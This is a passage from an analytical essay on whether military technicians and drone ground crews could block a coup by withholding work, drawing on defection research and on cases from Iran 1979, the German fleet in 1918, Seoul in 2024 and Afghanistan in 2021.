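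Stephan and Chenoweth counted security forces as defecting only when there was a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders. They report that defections made nonviolent campaigns forty-six times more likely to succeed, but that figure refers to the odds of success, not the probability. If half of campaigns without defections succeeded, the same ratio would mean that about 98% of campaigns with defections did (leaving partial successes aside). The estimate is based on only 94 campaigns, so the exact number deserves little weight. For violent campaigns, they found that defections had no statistically significant effect.

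The two researchers later published a book under the same title, with a more modest estimate. E-International Relations' review of *Why Civil Resistance Works* reports that defections increased the probability of success by 60%. In April 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables for the 2011 book. That same month, Crabtree and Holbein argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book had misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August 2026 reply that calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. It doesn't directly undermine the link between defection and success, but it is a reason to be careful with figures from the same body of work.

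A more basic problem is that soldiers also defect because a campaign is already winning, just as the deserters in Tokyo left a revolt that was already losing. The 2008 data include any large defection up to the end of a campaign, so a regiment that changed sides on the last day counts as much as one that refused the first order to shoot. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their research design could not show causation because it did not account for the order of events.

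If Singh is right, soldiers leave a ruler because they expect him to fall, and their leaving brings him down. Cause and effect are therefore hard to separate, even in principle. An early refusal might start this process and a late one might only confirm its outcome, so the average effect of all defections is a poor guide to how much the first one matters.

Large-scale defection by the security forces also wasn't necessary for success, since it occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants or other civilians may sometimes abandon a regime when its soldiers do not, and they cite many of the European revolutions of 1989 as examples. This gives some support to the idea that unarmed workers can bring down a ruler. But ground crews may have only one night to change their minds during a coup, far less than the weeks civil servants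 may have during an uprising.

Other scholars think the army's behaviour is decisive. Albrecht and colleagues cite Barany among those who hold that a revolution can succeed only if the military shows restraint towards mass protest. This is compatible with the 52% figure, because an army can show restraint without disobeying anyone, for example if the ruler never orders it to shoot. Albrecht and colleagues also cite Nepstad's phrase "military-opposition alliances" for the idea that officers and protesters may want the same thing. But officers and protesters often want different things. Albrecht and colleagues think Egypt's generals were trying to preserve an authoritarian order when they removed President Mohammed Morsi in 2013. Unlike a striking ground crew, officers who abandon a ruler can take his place.

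Rulers' attempts to protect themselves from their own security forces can make refusal more likely. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that these forces defected more often where the ruler had used a broad set of such measures, known as coup-proofing. Dahl offers this as a reason why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly during an uprising. The cause could also run the other way, since a ruler who already distrusts his officers has more reason to take these measures. Either way, a plotter who surrounds technicians with guards and informers can't assume that this has made them loyal.

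Newer research separates the kinds of disloyalty that the 2008 article grouped together. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made three kinds more likely: shirking, open criticism of the regime or support for the opposition, and withdrawal of support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns. Shirking is the kind technicians could most easily copy. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) count shirking as defection and report that widespread defection brings nonviolent campaigns to a relatively quick end, so soldiers can help end a regime without firing at it.

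### What might make a refusal decisive

Seven features of soldiers could explain why their refusals have mattered. Soldiers often have most of them at once, so the historical cases can't show which are essential. Technicians might lack one or two and still be able to stop a coup.

1. Arms. Armed men can arrest the plotters as well as disobey them. But they often refuse without using their weapons. In a database of military indiscipline from 1945 to 2017, *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017*, just over a third of mutinies were violent.

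2. Presence in the capital. Soldiers near the parliament or the television station can affect the outcome more than soldiers in a distant province. Capozza's model derives an actor's weight in a coup from arms, command and proximity, and gives no weight to numbers alone. Long-range drones complicate this, because a crew could service them far from the capital and still be essential to an attack there.

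3. Immediate effect. If soldiers stand still, an assault stops at once. A general can stockpile fuel before a coup, but he can't stockpile his soldiers' obedience.

4. Lack of substitutes. One regiment that the plotters trusted might have been enough to take the parliament in Moscow, but they didn't think they had one.

5. Visibility to others. A tank that turns around in a city square tells everyone watching that its crew has refused. This matters a great deal if Singh is right, and much less if coups are battles.

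6. Prior organization. Soldiers already belong to units with commanders, meeting places and radios, so one colonel's decision can keep hundreds of men in barracks. The same chain of command can also hand those men to a plotter, if the colonel joins him.

7. Contagion to further units. One refusal makes the next less frightening, because the second unit no longer expects to be alone. How far this spreads depends on how many others each unit needs to see refuse before it will do the same. A ground crew's refusal might spread to other ground crews, or to soldiers who had been waiting for somebody else to go first.

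## When technicians and support units refused

Support troops have refused orders several times in the past century or so, and in some of these cases the government fell within days. But support troops often have guns, or know where to find them, and clerks who surround a palace are acting as infantry. To judge whether drone crews could block a coup, we can therefore use only the cases where the outcome depended on the work that people stopped doing.

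### The homafars of Iran

The best-known case comes from the Iranian revolution. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left Iran on 16 January 1979 after a year of protests, and his last prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, stayed to govern. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, returned on 1 February and soon appointed a rival prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan. For about a week, Iran had two governments, and the armed forces had to choose between them.

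The homafars were the air force's technicians. *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military* (Roberts 1996) describes them as civilians on contracts who wore uniforms and ranked between the officers and the sergeants. They were well paid but got little respect, and they felt like outsiders among both the officers and the enlisted men. Their main grievance was that the air force kept them on after their contracts had run out, although they could have earned much more in private industry. The air force had grown from 22,000 people to 100,000 in seven years and probably couldn't spare them. Being hard to replace also gave the homafars bargaining power.

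The Shah had worked hard to protect himself from his armed forces. Roberts reports that the Shah personally approved every promotion above the rank of major and every take-off and landing by a military aircraft, and that he forbade the heads of the services to deal with one another. These precautions might have stopped a general or a pilot from turning on him, but they were no use against mechanics who refused to load aircraft.

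Some mechanics apparently did refuse. *The Iranian Air Force 1979-1982* (Frantzman 2005) recounts that many technicians joined the street demonstrations from 3 February. At the Doshan Tappeh air base in Tehran, personnel "refused to arm, or service" aircraft and helicopters that the government might use against demonstrators. This is what a technicians' veto would look like, but the evidence is thin. Frantzman published his essay on a blog and took the sentence about the refusal from a book by Edgar O'Ballance. He doesn't report how many people refused, on which days, or whether the air force had to cancel any flights.

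Some aircraft kept flying. Time's *Aftermath of a conflict that looked like the start of civil war* reports that heavily armed Chinook helicopters flew overhead all day while rebels at the base prepared for an attack. The army had its own aviation branch, so its crews may have serviced helicopters that the air force's technicians wouldn't. The government also had foreign technicians in the country, and the fighting trapped about 70 American military and civilian technicians at Doshan Tappeh.

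The government also didn't need aircraft to clear a street, because it had soldiers and tanks. So the refusal probably failed two of the conditions for a veto, because the work wasn't necessary and other people could do at least some of it. A similar refusal would have hurt a government more if its main force was drones.

The air force men also defied the government openly without revealing who they were. On 7 or 8 February, a large group in uniform went to the school where Khomeini was staying and saluted him. A photographer took their picture from behind, so it showed their uniforms but not their faces, and the newspaper *Kayhan* printed it on its front page. The high command called the photograph a fake, and the government tried but failed to identify the men. They are usually remembered as homafars, although Sahimi (2010), in *The Ten Days That Changed Iran*, describes them as junior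 officers. The photograph was one of the main topics when senior generals met Bakhtiar the next day.

The photograph showed the whole country that air force men had gone over to Khomeini, which a refusal disguised as a fault would not have done, and it still didn't reveal who they were.

### The fight at the air base

According to Sahimi, a television programme set off the fighting on the evening of 9 February. The military-run channel showed film of Khomeini's return as a gesture to his supporters, and air force cadets at the base began to chant a religious salute. Officers loyal to the Shah insulted them, and the quarrel turned into a gunfight. The night watch called for the Imperial Guard, the army's elite troops. A cleric shouted the news in the streets, and people broke the curfew and ran to the base because they expected a massacre.

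Time reported that thousands of civilians reinforced the rebels, and that 8,000 leftists joined them later. Leaders with bullhorns told men with military experience to collect weapons from a nearby garage, while others broke into the base's armoury and looted it. The crowd posted guards at the gates, filled sandbags and made petrol bombs. Elsewhere in Tehran, soldiers gave their weapons away. Newspaper reports of 12 February, which the website Fire Next Time reproduces in English, describe members of the city guard handing guns to young people who showed their military discharge cards. Iran had conscription, so many men in the crowd already knew how to use a rifle.

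The sources disagree about who won at the base. Roberts writes that the Guard had tanks and helicopters but planned its attack badly and failed to dislodge the technicians. According to Time's *IRAN*, the Guard controlled most of the base by morning. Control of the base hardly mattered by then, because the weapons were already in the city.

Over the next day, crowds captured police stations and blocked a highway to keep out reinforcements from the west. Defenders of the air force academy disabled five tanks and captured three more. Meanwhile, General Abdolali Badrei, who commanded the ground forces, was planning a military takeover of Tehran. A major in his office copied the plans and telephoned a newspaper. Sahimi thinks the publication of the plans ended the plot, even though the revolutionaries already knew about it.

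On 11 February, the senior commanders met and declared the armed forces neutral. Bakhtiar's government fell the same day. Sahimi reports 126 dead in Tehran by late 10 February and another 229 on the 11th. The Imperial Guard's position at the end is unclear. Sahimi reports that its commander had already promised not to act against the people, while Faramarzi, writing for the website LobeLog, describes the Guard as the only force still defiant after the declaration.

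The rebels at the air base therefore helped to stop a coup as well as bring down a government. But they used guns and had help from thousands of civilians who could reach the base on foot. Technicians at a remote drone base would have no such crowd. They might also lack useful weapons, since people can't do much with missiles made for drones.

### Whether the homafars were decisive

Roberts quotes the sociologist Said Amir Arjomand, who thought the homafars were the most important unit the revolutionaries won over and were "decisive in precipitating the final split in the army". Roberts largely agrees and calls the clash at the base the "vital catalyst". But he thinks the result had more to do with widespread opposition to the Shah, soldiers' reluctance to shoot their countrymen and commanders' inability to act without the Shah's orders than with the rebels' fighting strength.

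The homafars may not have started the fight. In Roberts's account, soldiers fired on technicians demonstrating for Khomeini, but Sahimi and Time both trace the fighting to cadets. The cadets may have been training as technicians, or later writers may have used that name for everyone at the base because the homafars were the best-known group.

Martins (2023) argues in *Learning From Khomeini* that the army had already collapsed from within before the fighting at the base. He points out that the high command had to replace a division commander because of dissent throughout his unit, that Imperial Guard soldiers had murdered some of their officers, and that senior generals were already discussing a change of regime with revolutionary leaders. By one estimate, about 60% of armed forces personnel deserted during the uprising of late 1978 and early 1979.

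However, the collapse wasn't complete. According to Roberts, soldiers killed at least 15 people at a demonstration in Tehran on 26 January and another 35 in the city three days later. The Imperial Guard was still willing to attack the air base in February. The army had lost much of its strength but kept some of the units that a coup would have needed most. Badrei's report to the other commanders on 11 February fits both views. He said the ground forces had not been in a good position to begin with and had been incapable of any action since the previous night.

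Martins also argues mainly against scholars who credit Marxist guerrillas. He accepts that the homafars began the fighting and the guerrillas joined later. The two views are compatible, because technicians who change sides are part of an army's collapse.

Under the other rival explanation, civilians deserve the credit. Jafari argues in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018) that strikes by oil workers from September 1978 to February 1979 "paralyzed and fractured the state" and opened the way for the insurrection. He notes that the Shah had stayed in power despite mass demonstrations since January 1978. In September, the protests shifted mainly from the streets to the workplaces, and general strikes followed in October and November. Jafari thinks the oil strikes led to Iran having two competing governments.

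Jafari has good evidence about the strikes, including reports by the Shah's secret police and interviews with 20 oil workers. It is harder to tell how much the strikes affected the army. The Guard could still send tanks and helicopters to the air base after five months of strikes, so the army wasn't immobilized. Time reported that Tehran residents were queuing to fill their cars at petrol stations during the fighting, so even civilians could still get some fuel. The strikes seem to have hurt the government's ability to run the country much more than its ability to fight over a single weekend.

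If Jafari is right, the oil workers are a better precedent than the homafars for technicians blocking a coup. The oil workers had scarce skills and no guns, and they weakened a ruler by stopping work. But this took months, which would be too slow if a plotter needed only one night to seize power.

The government would probably have fallen soon even without the homafars. On 7 February, the staff of eleven ministries announced that they would take orders only from Bazargan, which left Bakhtiar little to govern with. The rebellion at the air base probably determined when and how the government fell. It armed civilians and drew the Guard into a fight before Badrei could use it for a coup. There is no good evidence that the earlier refusal to service aircraft changed anything.

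### Stokers and ground crews who stopped work

In October 1918, the crews of the German fleet had a clearer effect by refusing to work. Germany was close to defeat, and its new government was seeking an armistice. The admirals planned one last battle against the Royal Navy without telling the chancellor, Prince Max of Baden. Like the plotters in a coup, they were about to use the state's weapons for something the government had not approved, though they weren't trying to seize power.

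When the fleet assembled off Wilhelmshaven on 29 October, sailors on several battleships refused to take part. On some ships, the stokers, who fed coal into the boilers, put out the fires. A steamship can't move without steam, and raising steam again takes hours. The mutiny led the admirals to give up the planned battle. Torpedo boats then aimed their weapons at two of the rebellious battleships, the *Thüringen* and the *Helgoland*, and the mutineers on board surrendered.

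The navy made things worse by sending one squadron to Kiel, where the sailors found allies among soldiers and dockworkers. They controlled the city by 4 November, and the revolution spread across Germany. The Kaiser lost his throne on 9 November. By then, the rebels had rifles and the support of crowds, so the stokers' refusal explains the cancelled battle much better than it explains the end of the monarchy.

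The stokers had an unusually strong reason to refuse. Rumours of a suicidal last battle had gone around the fleet, and a stoker who kept the boilers going would have sunk with the ship. A drone technician who obeys a plotter may feel guilty, but is unlikely to die as a result. The deckhands refused too, so the admirals might have had to abandon the plan even if the stokers had obeyed.

In January 1946, ground crews of Britain's Royal Air Force went on strike because the government was taking so long to send them home after the war. The strikes began at Karachi and spread to about 60 stations, from India and Ceylon to Singapore. Perhaps 50,000 men took part. The strikes were peaceful and lasted three to eleven days, depending on the station. Courts martial punished a few of the leaders, but the government brought the men home faster. Indian airmen and sailors held their own protests in the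 following weeks.

This is the best evidence that military technicians can organize a mass refusal without using weapons. But the strikers had days to spread the strike, and technicians facing a coup might not. The stakes were also low. Britain was no longer at war and could leave aircraft on the ground for a week, and the strikers wanted something the government had already promised. A coup plotter who faces prison or execution if he fails has much less room to compromise.

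### Support troops who used their guns

In Bangladesh, support troops themselves attempted a coup early on 2 October 1977, when army signallers and air force men tried to overthrow President Ziaur Rahman. Hundreds of soldiers looted the armouries after a prearranged signal, and several hundred airmen from a nearby base joined them. At about 2:40 a.m., some 700 of them stormed the army's central ordnance depot. By 5 a.m., they held the government radio station, where Sergeant Afsar Ali Khan announced that a revolution had taken place and that he was its leader.

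The mutiny was practically over by 8 a.m. Infantry retook the radio station, and a single company cleared the airport terminal, killing at least 20 mutineers there. The mutineers had killed eleven air force officers but failed to win over the army's fighting units. In the two months after the trials began, the state hanged 1,143 soldiers and airmen, according to official records.

The mutineers left their posts and fought as infantry rather than trying to win by withholding work, and the real infantry beat them. Signallers might have done more damage by cutting the links between loyal units. As it was, a lieutenant whom the mutineers had ordered out of the radio station reportedly walked to a nearby hotel and telephoned for help. Afterwards, President Ziaur Rahman disbanded several signals units and a supply and transport battalion. He also considered disbanding the air force and giving the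 army an aviation wing instead, so he had little to fear from a strike by air force mechanics.

CAPSAT, the corps that provides Madagascar's army with personnel, administrative and technical services, has helped to remove two presidents. In March 2009, a month after the presidential guard shot demonstrators in the capital, CAPSAT soldiers announced that they would no longer obey orders to put down protests. Other units joined them or stood aside, and soldiers seized one of the presidential palaces. Nine days after the mutiny began, President Marc Ravalomanana gave up power, which passed to his rival, Andry Rajoelina.

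Sixteen years later, CAPSAT turned on Rajoelina. Young people had been protesting for weeks, at first about water and power cuts. On 11 October 2025, CAPSAT soldiers called on the rest of the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, and joined the protesters in the capital. Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October, Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the military was taking power, and he became president.

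CAPSAT had rifles, vehicles, officers and a base in the capital, and it refused what any infantry unit might have refused. Neither president fell because the army's paperwork or repairs had stopped. CAPSAT's support work may have helped indirectly, since it reportedly looked after some of the army's weapons stores. This is discouraging for a technicians' veto, because support troops with enough weapons to stop a coup may also have enough to carry one out.

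### Forty minutes in Seoul

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Some were to go by helicopter through restricted airspace over Seoul, so officers at the army's Capital Defense Command had to clear the flight. They withheld clearance because nobody would tell them what the flight was for. Army headquarters eventually approved the flight itself, and the helicopters landed shortly before midnight, about 40 minutes late.

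At about 1 a.m., the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him later that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

If the helicopters had been on time, the troops would have had nearly two hours at the Assembly before the vote instead of little more than one. The motion needed votes from 151 of the 300 members, so the soldiers could have blocked it by keeping out just 40 of those who got in. An extra 40 minutes might have been enough. But the lawmakers also had help from staff who barricaded the doors, citizens who gathered outside and soldiers who showed little enthusiasm for the job, so nobody can tell whether the extra time would have changed the outcome.

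Keeping the officers ignorant worked against the plotters, even though ignorance is supposed to stop workers from refusing. The officers' job was to check flights over the capital, and an unexplained flight failed the check, so they could refuse it without recognizing a coup or deciding to resist one.

This protection is easy to lose. Plotters could have prepared a believable cover story, or put an ally in charge of clearances beforehand. If software approves flights, a plotter who controls the software wouldn't have to explain a flight to anyone.

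### The cases side by side

| Case | What they withheld | How fast it took effect | Armed? | Who joined | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fleet, 1918 | Steam, and obedience to the order to sail | Within about a day | They had access to ships' weapons, and rifles later at Kiel | Deckhands, then soldiers and dockworkers | The admirals cancelled the battle, and the monarchy fell within two weeks |
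| Royal Air Force, 1946 | Work on the ground | Over several days | They used no weapons | Ground crews at about 60 stations | The men got home sooner |
| Bangladesh, 1977 | Nothing specific to their trades | Did not apply | Yes, from looted armouries | Signallers and airmen, but not the infantry | The coup failed within hours, and mass executions followed |
| Iran, 1979 | Reportedly, the arming and servicing of aircraft | No known effect; the armed revolt took about two days | Yes, once the fighting began | Thousands of civilians and leftists | The armed forces declared themselves neutral, and the government fell |
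| Madagascar, 2009 | Obedience to orders to put down protests | Nine days | Yes | Other army units | The president lost power to his rival |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Obedience to orders to shoot | Three days | Yes | Protesters and other units | The president fled, and a CAPSAT colonel replaced him |
| Seoul, 2024 | Clearance for a flight | At once, for about 40 minutes | Yes, but weapons played no part | Nobody had to | Parliament voted down martial law, and the president later lost office |

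It is hard to credit guns alone for the cases where a government fell within days, although weapons are the most noticeable of the features that might explain the power of soldiers' refusals. The rebels in Iran and in both CAPSAT mutinies had guns, but they were also in the capital and had large protest movements on their side. The Bangladeshi mutineers had guns and were in the capital too, but they had no such movement behind them and the infantry stayed loyal. Support troops may also be more willing to mutiny when a government already looks weak, just as soldiers are more likely to leave a ruler who is losing.

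Withholding skilled work achieved less. It helped to cancel a battle, held up some helicopters and got men home sooner. But blocking a coup may not take much more than that. If the plotters need to reach parliament before the lawmakers do, one cancelled or delayed flight could ruin their plan. The officers in Seoul and the stokers are therefore more relevant to blocking a coup than the homafars, though neither group brought down a government by itself.

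The stokers and the airspace officers both did work that plotters can't easily get done in advance. A ship has to keep its boilers lit until it sails, and plotters can't request clearance for a secret flight days ahead without attracting questions. A drone crew would likewise have more power to block a coup if the drones needed people at launch, or to keep a data link running during the flight, than if people only had to load fuel and missiles beforehand.

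Neither group needed the other features as much. Few people outside the command in Seoul knew about the delay at the time, so it could hardly have inspired other units. The officers there didn't need to organize a movement, because the flight had to pass through their office. The stokers did depend on numbers, because a few men on one ship couldn't have kept the whole fleet in harbour.

### The refusals that nobody remembers

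These seven cases are a poor guide to how often such refusals work. They are famous mostly because something dramatic happened afterwards. A mechanic who refused an order, went to prison and changed nothing is unlikely to appear in a history book. Even the one clear failure, in Bangladesh, is well known partly because the state executed so many people.

The distortion could be large. Suppose support crews refused 100 times and succeeded 10 times. If historians recorded eight of the 10 successes but only four of the 90 failures, a reader would see eight successes in 12 cases and put the success rate at 67%, when it was 10%.

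Some successful refusals must also be missing from the record. A technician who grounded an aircraft by inventing a fault had every reason to keep quiet about it, and his commanders may have gone on believing the fault was real.

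## How long an armed force runs once its technicians stop work

Technicians can stop a coup by refusing to work only if the plotters run out of usable aircraft before they have won. That depends on how long the plotters need their force and how long it keeps working after the technicians stop.

Coups are usually short. The failed attempts in Seoul and Bangladesh were over within hours, and those in Moscow and Tokyo within three or four days. Famous failures may not be typical, but Powell and Thyne also count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. This suggests that a week is a generous estimate of how long plotters need their forces to keep running, and some may need their drones for only one night.

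Technicians also tend to stop work only once a coup is under way. If they learn about it from the first broadcast, the plotters may have had the whole previous day to get the aircraft ready. The effect of the stoppage then depends on how much work is left.

### Work that stops a flight tonight

SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, describes how American advisers divided the work of ground crews. "Launch and recovery" means preparing an aircraft for one flight and securing it afterwards. It includes refuelling, topping up the oil, checking the tyres, fitting mission equipment, and inspecting the aircraft before and after it flies. "Organizational maintenance" means routinely inspecting, lubricating and adjusting the aircraft and replacing parts. Contractors often do bigger jobs, such as overhauling an engine.

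An aircraft can't make another flight if nobody refuels it. If technicians only stop lubricating it, it can keep flying, but each flight is more likely to end in a breakdown. A plotter would probably accept that risk, because he needs only a few flights and a drone has no pilot on board to object.

The times below are rough estimates, and they assume that people do all the work.

| Work | When its absence is felt | Can plotters get it done in advance? |
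|---|---|---|
| Clearing the flight | At once | Only with a believable reason for the flight |
| Launching | At once | No |
| Running the data link | Within minutes, unless the drone can fly without it | No |
| Fuelling and arming | When the drone needs its next load | Yes, for one flight per drone |
| Routine inspection and lubrication | After days or weeks | Yes |
| Replacing worn parts | After weeks, or sooner with heavy use | Partly |
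| Overhaul | After months | Yes |

How long a plotter can do without the crews who fuel and arm his drones depends on how many he needs in the air at once. Suppose he has 40 drones, all fuelled and armed before the coup, and each can fly for 12 hours. If he launches them together, they will all be back on the ground after 12 hours, and he will have no air force until somebody refuels them. If he keeps only ten in the air at a time, his fuel will last 48 hours. With five at a time, it will last 96.

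But making the fuel last longer gives the launch crew more chances to refuse. With ten drones in the air at a time, the crew has to launch a new group every 12 hours, and by the second launch they have probably heard about the coup. A plotter who wants to surprise his own technicians has to use most of his drones in the first wave.

### How many people a drone needs

The US Air Force used to say that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator, an early armed drone, in the air for 24 hours, and 300 for the larger Global Hawk, a surveillance drone. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. People have used these numbers, including in the LessWrong exchange of 2013, to argue that drones need more support than fighters.

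The comparison doesn't work because the units are different. An F-16 mission might last four hours, so filling a day would take six. If a crew of 100 could handle two missions in an eight-hour shift, the air force would need three crews, or 300 people, for the same 24 hours. By that measure, the Predator needs far fewer people than the F-16.

Neither figure measures how many people could stop a drone from attacking. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, relied on people from more than 30 career fields, including pilots, sensor operators, mechanics, intelligence staff and weather forecasters. The Air Force was flying 60 patrols a day, which at 168 people each would have taken about 10,000 people. Many of them were there to make use of the video, and a plotter who already knows which building he wants to hit can do without most of them. A commenter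 on a pilots' forum objected in 2012 that the usual figures counted whole squadrons, and that no more than 20 people worked on one Predator over 24 hours. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but 20 is probably closer than 168 to the number of people who could stop a drone from attacking during a coup.

These figures are also old, and the Air Force has wanted to use fewer people. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), Lieutenant General Steven Kwast said the service was working on a way to get more intelligence from "less people, for less money". He was describing a goal, which doesn't show how many people a large drone needs today.

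Small drones need fewer people per aircraft but need them more often. One person can charge a quadcopter, attach a small explosive and launch it. But its battery may last only half an hour, so keeping one above a square for 24 hours would take 48 launches. If the people who change the batteries walked out, no drones would be left above the square within the hour, but almost anyone could take over their job.

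### Afghanistan loses its mechanics

The best recent evidence on the slower kinds of work comes from Afghanistan in 2021. In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its contractors as well as its troops. Those contractors did most of the maintenance on most of the Afghan air force's aircraft. SIGAR's quarterly *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) shows that the number of contract mechanics, excluding those who worked on Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, fell from 409 in April to 101 in June.

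The air force flew about 11,300 hours between April and June, almost the same as in the previous three months. But the share of its aircraft ready to fly dropped at the end of that period. For the American-made Black Hawk helicopter, it was 77% in April and May and 39% in June. For the AC-208, a light attack plane, it fell from 93% to 63%.

That loss of readiness is a disaster for an army at war, but it would barely hinder a coup plotter. If the Black Hawk figure had fallen steadily through June, it would have dropped by about nine percentage points a week, leaving about 68% of the helicopters ready after the first week.

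The division of labour between Afghans and contractors helps explain why the aircraft kept flying. SIGAR found that in 2020 American advisers were confident the Afghans could handle launch and recovery alone for some types of aircraft, but not the deeper maintenance. So when the contractors left, the Afghans lost mostly the kind of work that aircraft can go without for a while. Commanders also put off maintenance, and every type of aircraft was flying at least 25% past its recommended service interval.

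The effect of losing mechanics is hard to isolate in this case. The Taliban were attacking across the country, so the aircraft were flying hard and taking damage. The remaining Black Hawk contractors slowed the decline by switching from training Afghans to repairing helicopters. The AC-208 got worse even though the air force had, on paper, more qualified mechanics for it than it needed, so the loss of contractors can't fully explain that aircraft's decline. It better explains the decline of the Black Hawk, for which the Afghans had no qualified mechanics at the two higher levels.

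The advisers had predicted in January 2021 that, without contractors, none of the aircraft would stay combat-effective for more than a few months. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later said that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action "in a matter of months", according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*. Sadat had reason to blame the Americans for the defeat, but his figure is consistent with the 39% readiness reported for June.

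Losing contractors also made parts harder to find. Former Afghan officials told SIGAR that American contractors controlled the database of supply depot stock, and that after the contractors left, Afghans had almost no way to look anything up. One former interior ministry official said the ministry had what it needed but didn't know where it was. A few people who run a supply database can therefore cause a shortage by stopping work, even when the depots are full, and perhaps faster than mechanics can by leaving aircraft unrepaired.

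The shortages helped bring the government down. The army needed aircraft to supply bases that the Taliban had surrounded, and when too few could fly, soldiers ran out of ammunition. News that help wasn't coming discouraged other soldiers, as Singh's theory would predict. But pay, corruption and negotiated surrenders also mattered, and the collapse took months. The army's commandos carried enough supplies for missions of up to 72 hours, which is longer than many coups last.

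### Saudi Arabia's jets

Saudi aircraft would soon stop flying without British workers, according to a former employee of BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence contractor. He told the makers of *Britain's Hidden War*, a Channel 4 documentary about the war in Yemen, that with the number of aircraft the Saudis had and the demands on them, "in 7 to 14 days there wouldn't be a jet in the sky."

He had worked there until a few months earlier, so he probably knew the work well. But he was one anonymous witness making a prediction, and workers may overestimate how much depends on them. He was predicting what would happen if British military support for Saudi Arabia stopped. Britain has managed that support for more than four decades, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of contracts by the Ministry of Defence* (2025), and BAE is the prime contractor on a programme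 that began in 1986.

Even if he was right, his estimate was for an air force bombing another country every day. A plotter who needed a few flights over his own capital would strain his aircraft much less, so they might last longer than two weeks.

The estimate would be too long if the British workers also loaded the weapons. An agreement between the two governments reportedly commits British personnel to remain available for the "arming and support" of Saudi Tornado jets during a conflict. If nobody else could arm the jets, a walkout would stop the bombing once the jets already loaded had flown. The effect therefore depends on how many Saudis can load the weapons, which is probably easier to learn than repairing a radar.

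### Iran's air force after the revolution

Iran's air force was badly weakened when Iraq attacked on 22 September 1980. By estimates Frantzman collected, it had lost about half its pilots and 15–20% of its officers, sergeants and technicians in the revolution and the purges that followed. A failed coup in July 1980 led to more arrests and executions. Dadpay and Azodi (2020), in *How the Iranian air force turned the tide of the Iran-Iraq war*, quote officers from the base at Bushehr, where councils of non-commissioned officers had taken charge. One officer had to ask a council for permission to have guests. Another recalled that the homafars, the technicians who had rebelled in 1979, were "often on strike", and that he was returning from a meeting with some of them when the Iraqis attacked.

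Within hours of Iraq's invasion in September 1980, eight Iranian Phantoms attacked two air bases in Iraq. On 23 September, Iran sent about 140 aircraft, nearly a third of the 447 combat aircraft it had on paper. A year and a half of purges, labour strikes and poor maintenance had not prevented one very large attack.

This doesn't mean the aircraft could fly without technicians, because the homafars probably went back to work and loaded them when the war began. The officer who had been meeting the strikers said that everyone united then. Their earlier strikes had delayed maintenance but left the aircraft usable. A plotter couldn't expect angry technicians to return to work as they might during a foreign invasion, because the coup itself may be their reason for stopping.

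The air force then declined fast. Frantzman gives an estimate of perhaps 25 airworthy aircraft by the spring of 1981. Combat explains part of the fall, since Iran may have lost 90 aircraft by the end of October 1980. But the main problem seems to have been a shortage of parts, because the United States had supplied the aircraft and no longer sold spares for them. The Iranians stripped some aircraft to repair others. The number of airworthy aircraft later rose to about 50 as Iran secretly obtained parts from American, Israeli and other foreign sources.

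A shortage of people is a weaker explanation for the low point, because people were returning. President Bani-Sadr had persuaded Khomeini to release many imprisoned pilots and technicians, and veterans who had deserted or left the country came back to fight. Later in 1981, the government grounded the air force because one of its pilots had flown Bani-Sadr into exile, but this happened after the spring, so it can't have caused the earlier fall. All these figures come from older books that relied partly on wartime news reports, and some are hard to reconcile.

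A force needs both skilled people and spare parts, as Iran's Phoenix missiles also show. Captain Rassi, an Iranian veteran, told Air & Space Magazine for its article *Persian Cats* that technicians from the American company Hughes had sabotaged 16 of the missiles before leaving. The Iranians had the skill to repair them but lacked the parts, and they later fixed all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy. In Afghanistan, many of the parts were in the country, but the people who could find and fit them had left.

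Iran is limited evidence for a technicians' veto, because foreign suppliers caused much of its military decline and a country's own mechanics can't impose an arms embargo. Mechanics could lose, hide or damage parts, which would keep aircraft on the ground even after someone else took over their jobs. But that is sabotage, which is much harder to pass off as slow work.

### What machines can already do

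Machines already do some of the work of ground crews. Commercial docking stations can launch, land and recharge a small drone with nobody on site. Some missiles and one-way attack drones launch from sealed containers that people loaded long before launch. People still install and maintain this equipment, but they do so as routine work, when they have no reason to refuse.

Loading explosives and repairing large aircraft are harder to automate. A mechanic may have to find an unexpected fault, reach into a cramped space and free a seized bolt. Diagnostic software helps him work faster, but he still has to remove the faulty part. Air forces publish little about how far they have automated this work. As of late 2026, large military drones probably still depend on people to rearm and repair them, though a successful prototype could change this within a few years.

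If that is right, the order in which jobs are being automated weakens technicians' ability to stop a coup. Launching and recharging are among the easiest jobs for machines to take over, and also among those that disrupt operations immediately when nobody does them. Mechanics who do complicated repairs may keep their jobs much longer, but a plotter can do without them for a week. A base could therefore still employ hundreds of people its commander couldn't replace, even though none of them could stop that night's flights by refusing to work.

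### Which crews could stop a coup

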